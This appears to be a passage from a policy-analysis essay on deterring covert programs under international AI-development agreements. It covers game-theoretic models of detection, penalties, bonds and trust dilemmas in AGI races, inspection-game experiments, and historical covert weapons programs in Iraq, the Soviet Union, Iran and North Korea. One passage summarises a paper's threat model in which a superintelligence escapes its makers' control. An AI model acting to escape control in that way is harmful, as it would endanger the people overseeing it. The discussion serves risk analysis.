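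The leader can work this out before it starts its program. If it expects that, once caught, it can close the program, apologise and keep its share, it stands to lose only the money it has spent. Deterring it then requires a detection probability of 0.92, whatever penalties the agreement sets. A study by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021) lists accommodation and negotiating a new agreement among the possible responses to a violation, alongside sanctions and military action.

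Forgiveness can still make sense. A government that started its program as insurance might give it up if the partners offered better guarantees, and a cheat that knows it will lose everything once caught has no reason to stop halfway. An agreement could impose a smaller penalty on a member that confesses before inspectors find anything. The reduction would have to be small, though, or governments might start programs planning to confess if the work went badly.

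A bond avoids part of the problem because the member pays the penalty in advance. Each member could deposit money with a trustee, who would return it with interest at the end of the project or keep it after a proven violation. With D = 0.5, replacing the uncertain penalty of 10 with a bond of 20 would lower the sharing threshold from 40% to 30%. The project could then have three equal members, rather than two, and still deter all of them. But the three would have to deposit 60 in total, more than half of what the project is worth, and a poorer member might not have the money.

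For governments to take the bond seriously, it would have to be held where the depositor could not seize it. A bond posted by the United States and held in a New York bank would deter very little. The agreement could send forfeited money to countries outside the project so that the partners do not profit from a conviction. If the partners could vote to give the bond back, a cheat could bargain for its return, as it could over any other penalty.

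Automatic rules make forgiveness harder by changing what happens when members can't agree. Under the two-thirds rule in Forethought's draft, a member that cheats goes unpunished if the vote deadlocks. The reverse rule would suspend a member's share and access as soon as an independent panel found a violation, and would require two-thirds of the votes to restore them. If votes followed equity, the United States' 52% would no longer be enough to protect it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a rule like this: a complaint would bring back UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

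The parties to a penalty rule can always agree to ignore it, but the rule can require a member that cheated to win over many governments instead of one, including some that gain little from its return. Such a rule also shifts disputes from the penalty to the finding of a violation. A powerful member would then put its effort into influencing the panel, and an honest member would have less protection if the panel wrongly found against it.

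### How heavy penalties affect joining

For an honest government, false alarms reduce the value of membership to (1 − α)sV − αP. For example, a state might receive half of a project worth 100, face a 10% chance of a false alarm, and be able to get 40 by staying outside. With a penalty of 10, membership is worth 45 − 1 = 44, so the state joins. With a penalty of 100, membership is worth 45 − 10 = 35, so the state stays out even though it does not intend to cheat.

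This state will accept any penalty up to 50. But false alarms also weaken deterrence, so with D = 0.5 the penalty must be at least 12.5 to make the state comply once it has joined.

| Penalty P | Value of membership if loyal | Does the state join? | Would it comply as a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | Yes | No |
| 30 | 42 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 35 | No | Yes |

The range of workable penalties disappears quickly as detection gets worse. At D = 0.4, the smallest penalty that deters the state is about 53, which is more than it will accept. If the partners used a more accurate test that reduced false alarms to 5% while keeping D at 0.4, any penalty between about 39 and 150 would work.

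Governments will not all expect the same treatment. A state on bad terms with the others might put its chance of a wrongful conviction at 20%. Membership would then be worth only 40 to it even with no penalty, and the smallest penalty would keep it out. Partners who want such a state to join have to convince it that the procedure is fair. They could suspend payments during an investigation, return them with interest if the member is cleared, and reserve the heavy penalty for violations that the panel has confirmed by independent means.

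### Fines and bonuses in the laboratory

In the model, adding 10 to the value of a member's share deters cheating exactly as well as adding 10 to the penalty. A larger share also makes joining more attractive, but the partners have to provide it to every loyal member. A penalty that deters cheating uses almost no resources, because nobody has to impose it except by mistake.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) uses inspection-game experiments to compare fines for people who break a standard with bonuses for people who meet it. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. An inspector that collects the fines has more reason to inspect, while one that must pay a bonus whenever an inspection finds compliance has less. For example, if an employer can spend 15 on an inspection to avoid paying a wage of 20 to a shirking worker, the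 worker shirks 75% of the time in equilibrium. A fine of 5 lowers this to 60%, while a bonus of 5 raises it to 80%. Tsebelis's result that neither fines nor bonuses have any effect applies when the inspector's own payoffs don't change.

*Inducing Good Behaviour*, a briefing by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues for the University of Nottingham, describes an experiment in which fines reduced violations but bonuses did not get people to work harder. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, but the gain went to employers, and workers earned less than they did without fines.

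Fines and bonuses of this sort follow automatically from an inspection. Partners in an AI project would more likely have to decide whether to punish. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) studied that situation in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*. They recruited 178 people through a campus mailing list and put them in fixed employer-worker pairs, which each played at least 70 rounds. In every round the worker chose to work or shirk while the employer chose whether to inspect, with the same wage and inspection cost as above. A worker caught shirking automatically lost the wage.

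In some versions the employer could then spend up to 5 points to punish or reward the worker. Each point spent took 3 points from the worker or gave the worker 3. Some employers could do this only after an inspection, while others could do it in any round, since they could tell from their own earnings what the worker had done.

| What the employer could add | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
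| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| Punishment, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Punishment in any round | 55% | 29% |
| Reward in any round | 32% | 15% |

Rewards that employers could give in any round worked best, but partners in an AI project could not copy them. The employers could see at the end of each round whether the worker had shirked. A government that pays a partner for its loyalty cannot see whether the partner is cheating unless it inspects, and a hidden program might not affect the government's earnings until too late. The government's position is closer to the versions in which employers could reward or punish only after an inspection. In those versions, punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally, and punishments did so with fewer inspections.

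Employers often left shirking unpunished. When they could punish only after an inspection, they punished 62% of the workers they caught, although doing so took away a few of their own points at most and a reputation for toughness could have helped them in the many rounds ahead. The threat of punishment still seems to have deterred shirking. Actual punishment had less effect, since workers shirked in 48% of the rounds that followed the heaviest punishment and in 50% of those that followed none. This comparison could be misleading if employers chose to punish the most persistent shirkers hardest.

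In further sessions, each point an employer spent took away or gave the worker only one point instead of three. Neither punishments nor rewards then significantly affected shirking. This is discouraging for trade sanctions against a large economy, which may cost the senders almost as much as the target. Expulsion from a project that can manage without the cheat hurts the cheat much more than it hurts the remaining members.

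These findings are mainly evidence of how people use penalties, and the 29% shirking rates cannot be used to estimate how often states would break an agreement. The volunteers knew all the payoffs, earned about £13 on average, and could learn from dozens of rounds. A government may face the decision once, with only a guess at what its rivals want, and it has to answer to ministers, companies and voters. A worker who shirked gained 15 points and the game continued, but a covert program might end the contest.

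The workers also could not refuse to play. When employers could punish, they kept all the gains from reduced shirking, whereas with rewards both sides shared the gains. Governments can choose whether to join an agreement and would notice this difference, so one that relied on penalties alone might work well in a laboratory but attract few members.

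## Mutual suspicion and agreements with weak monitoring

In the models so far, a trusted inspector watches a member that may cheat. In a joint AI project, every member is both an inspector and a suspect. A government whose inspectors find nothing may still worry that they missed something, and start a hidden program as insurance. If its partner reasons the same way, both will start hidden programs even though neither wanted to break the agreement.

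### Hidden programs as insurance on both sides

A small change to the sharing model shows how this can happen. A member with half of the project expects to lose 60D + 5 by cheating. An undetected program brings it 60 if its partner is loyal, as before. Now suppose the program brings 120 if the partner has one too, because a member without a program could end up at the partner's mercy. If the member thinks its partner is cheating with probability u, it stays loyal when

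60D + 5 ≥ (1 − D)(60 + 60u).

| Detection probability D | Strongest suspicion at which the member stays loyal |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | cheats even if it trusts its partner completely |
| 0.50 | 17% |
| 0.55 | 41% |
| 0.60 | 71% |
| 0.65 | stays loyal even if it is sure its partner is cheating |

When D is between about 0.46 and 0.64, both governments comply if they trust each other and both cheat if they don't, even with the same inspectors, shares and penalties. At D = 0.5, a leaked intelligence report that raised each side's suspicion from 10% to 20% would be enough to make both start covert programs. The real danger may be greater, because a member's share could become worthless if its partner's program succeeded.

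### Two accounts of the payoffs

This example assumes that a member would comply if it were sure its partner would too. Researchers disagree about whether that is true of frontier AI. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers restraint if the other is also restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race.

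*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes a model that can produce either situation. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate and neglect safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the danger of accidents, misuse or war.

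A country that accelerates while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and a trust dilemma if the loss is larger. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows a country's expected payoff for two levels of danger.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
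|---|---|---|
| **Low danger (c = 10):** careful | 60 | 26 |
| **Low danger (c = 10):** accelerates | 74 | 50 |
| **High danger (c = 40):** careful | 60 | −4 |
| **High danger (c = 40):** accelerates | 44 | 20 |

At the lower danger, a country does better by accelerating than by holding back whatever its rival does, while at the higher danger this is true only if the rival accelerates. Racing is an equilibrium in both cases, because once one country accelerates, the other cannot avoid the loss of c by holding back.

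These payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival before it should hold back. It should do so if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. That threshold is 60% when c = 40 and 24% when c = 100. When c = 10, the threshold is above 100%, so a country should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost every mental task, is dangerous enough to make the situation a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival.

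Katzke and Futerman then derive three dangers from these assumptions. A rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack the data centres before the system was ready. A system able to defeat the world's armies would threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it, and they would be more likely to lose control if its abilities grew fast enough to leave every rival behind. Finally, if the system did obey, the few people in command of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A state that fears these dangers would rather nobody built the system, and will build it only if it expects someone else to.

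The payoff table in their paper does not fit this account. Read in the usual way, it makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. Swapping the payoffs for a lone cooperator and a lone racer produces a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. That threshold would support their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

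Another of their examples requires much more trust. In this example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. If the risks of war and domestic upheaval raised the total danger of building from 10% to 50%, it would need to be only more than 50% sure. So even if both governments face a trust dilemma, they may need a lot of evidence about each other.

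A larger military advantage also doesn't necessarily make restraint easier. It raises both c, because a loss of control becomes more dangerous, and the benefit of being first. If both double, restraint requires the same amount of trust as before.

The payoffs may differ again for a secret program. A rival that doesn't know about the program won't attack it, and a government that believes itself alone in the race may feel able to work carefully. Both effects would make cheating less dangerous. But the government might also hurry to finish before inspectors found the program, and it could not ask outside experts to check its work. Katzke and Futerman put little weight on secret programs because they think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide.

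Fear of AI may also affect where governments set a limit more than whether they obey it. Two frightened governments might agree to stop at a low level of capability, but each might then be tempted to go slightly further, since a small step past the limit could bring an advantage while adding little danger. They could face a trust dilemma over an all-out race and a prisoner's dilemma over small violations.

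Racing may stop being an equilibrium if the danger is great enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both racing and restraint are at intermediate risk, and only restraint is at high risk. Unlike in the RAND model, the leading firm can reduce the danger alone by pausing until safety research catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

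### Detection as punishment and as reassurance

In a prisoner's dilemma, detection works by making punishment possible. Abraham and colleagues show this with a repeated version of their game, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Both countries begin at the careful pace, but if either accelerates, both accelerate in every later round, a rule known as a *grim trigger*. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

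In their version, a country notices that its rival has accelerated after one round. A covert program might take longer to notice. Suppose the danger is 10, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and a country's other earnings from AI do not depend on its pace. A cheat gains its advantage of 24 only if AGI arrives before the other country notices, but it loses the 10 in any case. If noticing takes n rounds, cheating does not pay as long as

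24 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ≤ 10.

The other country therefore has five rounds to notice. If the chance of AGI rises to 25% a round, that country has only one round. Weak monitoring might be enough while AGI is far away and then fail when it is close.

Gan describes a related problem, in which an agreement to pause has a "clock". Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. As this time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These figures depend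 on invented payoffs, but they suggest that partners should improve their monitoring during an agreement even if nobody has cheated.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog makes a different case for cheating under Plan A, the group's proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. The reader argues that China would gain by joining and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down. This is a good reason for China to join but a weaker reason to cheat. If the United States discovered the project and started racing again, China would lose the slowdown, and the more it valued that slowdown, the more it would lose.

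In a trust dilemma, detection can work without punishment by giving each side a reason to believe that the other is complying. In the RAND example with the higher danger, a country needs to be 60% confident of its rival's restraint to hold back itself. Suppose it starts 50% confident, and its inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a hidden program if there is one. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 67%, and it holds back. Inspectors with only a 20% chance of finding a program would raise its confidence to 56%, which is not enough. A country that started only 30% confident would need a detection probability of at least 71%.

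Even a government that is certain of its partner's honesty has to worry that the partner may not trust it in return, since a partner that expects cheating will race. Leaving aside the risk that inspectors might learn its secrets, an honest government therefore benefits from letting good ones in. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it would prefer to inspect without being inspected.

False alarms are particularly harmful when an agreement depends entirely on trust. If inspectors raise a false alarm 10% of the time when they inspect an honest country, an alarm lowers the example country's confidence in the other country from 50% to 17%, and it races. When two honest countries each inspect the other once, there is a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Unless they investigate before reacting, a false alarm starts a race that neither country wanted.

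Inspectors may also need to find out how advanced a rival is. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which increases the risk of disaster. A country that learns it is far behind may give up. Reliable evidence that a suspected program is small could therefore prevent an overreaction, even if it does not clear the suspected country.

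Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement, because states that understood the dangers would have no reason to cheat. Verification would mainly help them to trust each other at the beginning. But a government cannot see its partner's payoffs. It may face a trust dilemma while its partner considers AI less dangerous and would cheat regardless. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way, and leave differing perceptions to future work. Until governments know more about their partners' views of the danger, they would be wise to seek enough detection and punishment to deter a partner that would gain by cheating. The same inspections would also reassure a partner that had nothing to gain from it.

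### Trading discoveries for restraint

Stafford and Trager ask whether two rivals could keep an agreement going by trading technology for restraint, with no outside authority to enforce it. Their paper is a preliminary draft from 2022, and they computed some of the results numerically, so the exact numbers are best treated as illustrations.

In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and one state starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. After seeing the results, the more advanced state can share some of its knowledge with the other.

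Both states benefit from shared discoveries, but a discovery that only the leader has is worth twice as much to the leader as a shared one. Eventually a discovery produces transformative AI, which ends the contest. The winner then benefits in every later period and the loser is harmed. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.

Without an agreement, the states race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both keep researching until one wins. Otherwise, a state that falls too far behind drops out.

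Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. But the leader keeps the final discovery, which produces transformative AI. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the race restarts and never stops.

Both sides can gain from this arrangement. The laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also rarer because only one state is trying out new technology.

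The main example in the paper uses these values:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Value of a payoff one period later, relative to now (δ) | 0.95 |
| Chance that a period of research produces a discovery (ν) | 0.4 |
| Chance that a new discovery at the frontier produces transformative AI (θ) | 0.1 |
| Expected harm to each state from one state's research, per period (λφ) | 0.25 |
| Total value of a discovery, per period (α) | 0.9 |
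| Winner's benefit, per period (τ) | 1 |
| Loser's cost, per period (κ) | 4 |

With these values and no agreement, a laggard would always choose to research, however far behind it was, so the leader can't wait for it to give up. Each discovery the laggard copied would bring it 0.45 a period from then on, which is worth about 8.6 at the start. A 40% chance of that is worth about 3.4, while the cost of research and the expected harm from accidents total 1.25.

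The agreement holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The table also gives the laggard's chance of winning an open race, calculated from the same values.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Would the laggard keep the agreement? | Would the leader keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

When the laggard is only one discovery behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of three or more, the leader has little to fear from a race, so it prefers not to share its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect", because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. With other values, several gaps may work, or none may.

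Surprisingly, the agreement fails when the stakes are lower. If the loser's cost falls from 4 a period to 1, the laggard has less to gain from racing and would accept the agreement at any gap. But the difference between winning and losing also falls, from 5 a period to 2, so the leader would no longer give up the extra profit from unshared discoveries to avoid a small risk of defeat. The leader would break the agreement at every gap.

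High stakes help here only because the laggard threatens to race and the leader can offer older knowledge in exchange for restraint, so raising the stakes does not always make rivals share. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study firms that choose whether to disclose or conceal an intermediate breakthrough, and find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage disclosure.

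The result also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race, either because the laggard gives up or because the leader shares technology to avoid the harm from a second research program. If they are worth too much, both states race at every gap. Stafford and Trager give sufficient conditions for the Goldilocks effect: the value of ordinary discoveries lies between these extremes, discoveries come fairly often, each has only a small chance of producing transformative AI, and the stakes are high.

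Gan's model gives another reason to worry about small gaps. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two closely matched powers may therefore be the most tempted to cheat and have the least time to respond if the other does.

### When one side cannot monitor the other

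In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption in two extensions. In both, one side cannot monitor the other at all.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving technology from the leader. It cannot make full use of a hidden discovery without giving itself away, so it benefits only once it starts to research openly. It can also expose itself by causing an accident, which ends the agreement. If the secret research goes badly, the laggard is no further behind than before.

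For some parameter values, the laggard gains from cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share anything. For others, the agreement can survive even without inspectors if transformative AI is likely to take many periods, or if accidents are frequent or costly. A laggard may then prefer free technology from the leader to paying for risky research with a distant reward. For some values, this is true even if secret research could never cause an accident and so could never be exposed by one.

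This is only partly reassuring for frontier AI. A covert program could train systems without deploying them, so outsiders might not see its accidents. The reward may also not stay distant, and a laggard that has complied for years could start to cheat when transformative AI seems near. Stafford and Trager expect that governments would often need at least enough verification to detect large-scale cheating. They suggest this may be realistic because others would probably notice the hiring and resources that a large program would need. A little undetected cheating might even help, by persuading a laggard to join an agreement it would otherwise reject.

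In the other extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the agreement requires it to hand over one discovery at regular intervals, whether or not it has made a new one. A missed transfer restarts the race. The laggard can check these transfers, but the gap is no longer constant. If the leader has a run of bad luck, it may have nothing left to share, and the agreement collapses even though nobody cheated. The computations suggest that such an agreement can exist if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and if each is unlikely to produce transformative AI.

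These extensions treat the two kinds of secrecy separately. A joint AI project might face both at once, with the laggard hiding research while the leader hides discoveries. Each side could then mistake the other's bad luck or accidents for a breach, so an agreement that can survive one kind of secrecy might not survive both.

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays the laggard in money instead of technology. The leader's advantage then grows over time, because the laggard is no longer learning anything. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would not race even without the payments, and the leader would then stop them. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so neither side agrees to the deal.

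This problem is worst when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off, because the laggard can predict quite accurately when the payments will end. An agreement to share technology can still work then, since it keeps the gap constant. If discoveries are rare, payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases only payments work.

In the earlier comparison of ways to share, revenue deterred a covert program better than know-how, partly because the partners could withhold it. But a leader can also withhold revenue from a loyal partner that has become too weak to threaten the leader. Know-how protects the laggard from this betrayal because the leader cannot take it back.

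### How the trade would work inside a joint project

Stafford and Trager compare their agreement to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A joint AI project differs from both because its members help to develop the frontier system. In the model, the laggard stops doing the dangerous research and learns only what the leader discovered some time ago. If members' researchers work together on the newest systems, the gap in knowledge may disappear, leaving the leader with no older discoveries to trade. In the main example, the agreement fails even at a gap of one.

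The project could preserve a gap by restricting its newest methods to the joint laboratory and releasing them to member governments after a delay. This resembles Stafford and Trager's suggestion that a leader could share all its research up to a certain date. A date would be easier to write into an agreement than a count of discoveries, which nobody knows how to measure. But a delay would do little to restrain a member whose researchers worked in the laboratory, because they would return home knowing the newest methods.

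A joint project also divides the final prize. In Stafford and Trager's agreement, the laggard accepts certain defeat in the race to transformative AI in return for older technology. A member with a share in the system would have much more reason to stay loyal, even if it were close behind the leader. But the leader would have to give up part of the prize as well as its older discoveries, so it might refuse a joint project with a distant rival even where it would have accepted the original agreement.

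Sharing know-how affects the incentives of both the leader and the laggard, as the sharing model can illustrate. In the earlier example, where a caught member could leave and race openly, the partners needed a detection probability of 0.89 to deter the leader and 0.56 to deter the laggard. Suppose that shared know-how makes the two equally likely to win a race, so that racing is worth 30 to each instead of 48 to the leader and 12 to the laggard. The partners then need a detection probability of 0.69 to deter either one. If the know-how also raises the laggard's covert gain from 60 to 75, they need 0.74 to deter the laggard.

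Sharing know-how makes the laggard more tempted to start a covert program but the leader much less tempted, because a leader that left the project would enter a race it might well lose. An inspectorate with a detection probability of 0.75 could not deter the leader before sharing, but it can deter both members afterwards. With a detection probability of only 0.6, it could deter the laggard before sharing, but it can deter neither member afterwards. Whether the partners should share know-how therefore depends on how good their detection is and which member they most need to restrain.

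A better-informed laggard could also make a renewed race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a different model to study when states deploy technology before they have learned to make it safe. In that model, a laggard that is not very capable avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Years of shared research could let it catch up before the agreement broke down.

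The partners might instead use hardware to keep the leader from racing ahead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how Plan A would make progress reversible. If the agreement broke down, the rivals could destroy each other's newly built computing power, either through kill switches or because the data centres stood in third countries. The leader could not then use the agreement to gain an overwhelming advantage, and the laggard would not need to learn the leader's methods to protect itself. But a kill switch works only on machines the partners know about, so a covert program would survive the breakdown and might become more valuable once the legal computing power was gone.

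Plan A assumes deep mistrust between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, each side would have to benefit from an agreement even if it expected the other to cheat in every possible way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) likewise says that getting states to keep their promises is a central challenge for agreements to share the benefits of advanced AI. It concludes that even rivals that did no AI research together would have to cooperate on the technical measures that made an agreement binding.

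Even if the two powers solved the problem of trust, they might not agree on how large a lead one should have over the other. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, terms Washington would probably reject. If the agreement preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Stafford and Trager's basic model supports this point, since the two sides race when no gap is acceptable to both, even though each can see everything the other does.

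## What covert weapons programs show

The models' payoffs are invented, so partners cannot use the models to learn how often hidden programs are discovered or what happens afterwards. Weapons treaties offer some evidence, because Iraq, the Soviet Union, Iran, North Korea and South Korea all hid forbidden work while belonging to an arrangement that gave them something in return for restraint. None of them part-owned a joint weapons laboratory, but their cases give a rough idea of how long a state can hide a large program and what consequences it faces when others find out.

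### Iraq before 1991

As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections and could buy civilian nuclear technology. It had French and Soviet research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel bombed the largest of these, Osirak, in 1981, and Iraq then began a secret program to enrich uranium. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992), two of the inspectors who later uncovered the program, estimated that it was worth $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

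Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors were visiting. Their job was to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and they did not search the other buildings. The agency had the authority to call a special inspection but had never done so, and Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member asking for one in Iraq.

Iraq also chose a method that nobody was watching for, electromagnetic separation, which uses powerful magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used it in the Manhattan Project, but most experts thought it too inefficient for anyone to try again. The Iraqis started from published American data and improved the process with modern electronics. They ordered the huge iron magnet cores from Europe in rough form, to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller,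 2017) recounts that a 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons program and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb. Acquisition path analysis, which lists every route to a weapon, might not have prevented this mistake, because analysts would probably have rated electromagnetic separation unattractive.

The Gulf War exposed the program largely by accident. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at a large building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. After the ceasefire, Iraq sent the UN a declaration that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, covered only material it had already reported to the IAEA. A defector then described a huge electromagnetic project. In June 1991, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound, where guards refused them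 entry but let some of them climb a water tower. From there they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them.

Eight of Tarmiya's planned 70 separators were working when the war began. With all 70 running as designed, the plant could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough uranium for its first bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

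UN inspectors then had the program's main facilities destroyed, a severe penalty for cheating. But Iraq faced that penalty because it had lost a war that, as Miller points out, was not primarily about its nuclear program. The case therefore provides little evidence of what the other treaty members would have done if they had discovered Tarmiya in peacetime.

### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

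The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members got very little from it beyond each other's promises, so they had almost nothing to withhold from a member that cheated. The Soviet Union expanded its program at about the time it joined. In 1973–74 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used drug and vaccine research as cover for weapons work.

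In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed infected meat, and scientists abroad argued about the evidence for years. In Stafford and Trager's model of secret research, an accident exposes the cheat and ends the agreement. The Sverdlovsk accident did neither, because Moscow's explanation was hard to disprove.

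The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the organisation began work. Even then, the British and American governments raised the matter privately because they had wider hopes for relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and the United States later helped pay to convert some of its laboratories to peaceful work. The case fits Iklé's 1961 warning that governments might detect a violation and still have no answer to it.

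### Iran's hidden enrichment sites

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and had foreign help with a power reactor at Bushehr. In 1985 it began secret work on centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, about 17 years after the work began. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another plant, which Iran had been building inside a mountain at Fordow for about three years.

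The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions on Iran until December 2006, more than four years after the exposure of Natanz. The IAEA's board also cancelled or suspended some of the agency's technical projects there. Several developing countries immediately protested that this threatened their own rights to peaceful technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Partners in an AI project could expect a similar reaction if they cut off a cheat's share, because other small members might fear for theirs.

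A 2015 agreement lifted most sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran then exceeded the limits openly. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and UN sanctions returned that September. The bombing damaged the known plants, but it also led to inspectors losing much of their access. At the end of 2025 the IAEA still could not verify what had become of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

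### North Korea before and during the Agreed Framework

The United States found North Korea's reactor early enough to stop it but took about ten years to act. American intelligence spotted the reactor under construction in 1982, two years after work had started, and realised in 1984 that it was the right size for making plutonium. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. According to Miller, the United States did not manage to organise international action until that year. By then, the IAEA concluded, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

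North Korea froze its plutonium program under the 1994 Agreed Framework. In return, the United States and its partners promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. In the second half of the 1990s, North Korea secretly began acquiring centrifuges with Pakistani help. The United States confronted North Korea about five years later, in October 2002, and the partners stopped the oil shipments within weeks.

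That was a quick penalty, and it failed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its old reactor, left the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006. Like the leader in the earlier example, it could walk out and race. It also had less to lose than the agreement suggested. Construction of the promised power reactors did not start until 2002, eight years after the signing, so a sceptical government might well have stopped expecting most of its share.

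In 2002, American officials suspected that North Korea had a uranium enrichment program, but they did not locate an enrichment plant either. North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists in 2010, when it had little left to fear from exposure.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's violations were tiny by comparison. In 1982 scientists in Seoul dissolved some irradiated uranium to study how to separate plutonium from it. In 2000 another group used lasers to enrich uranium, producing 200 milligrams with an average enrichment of 10% and a peak of 77%. A bomb takes many kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The government said it had not known about either experiment, and that only the head of the research institute had authorised the laser work.

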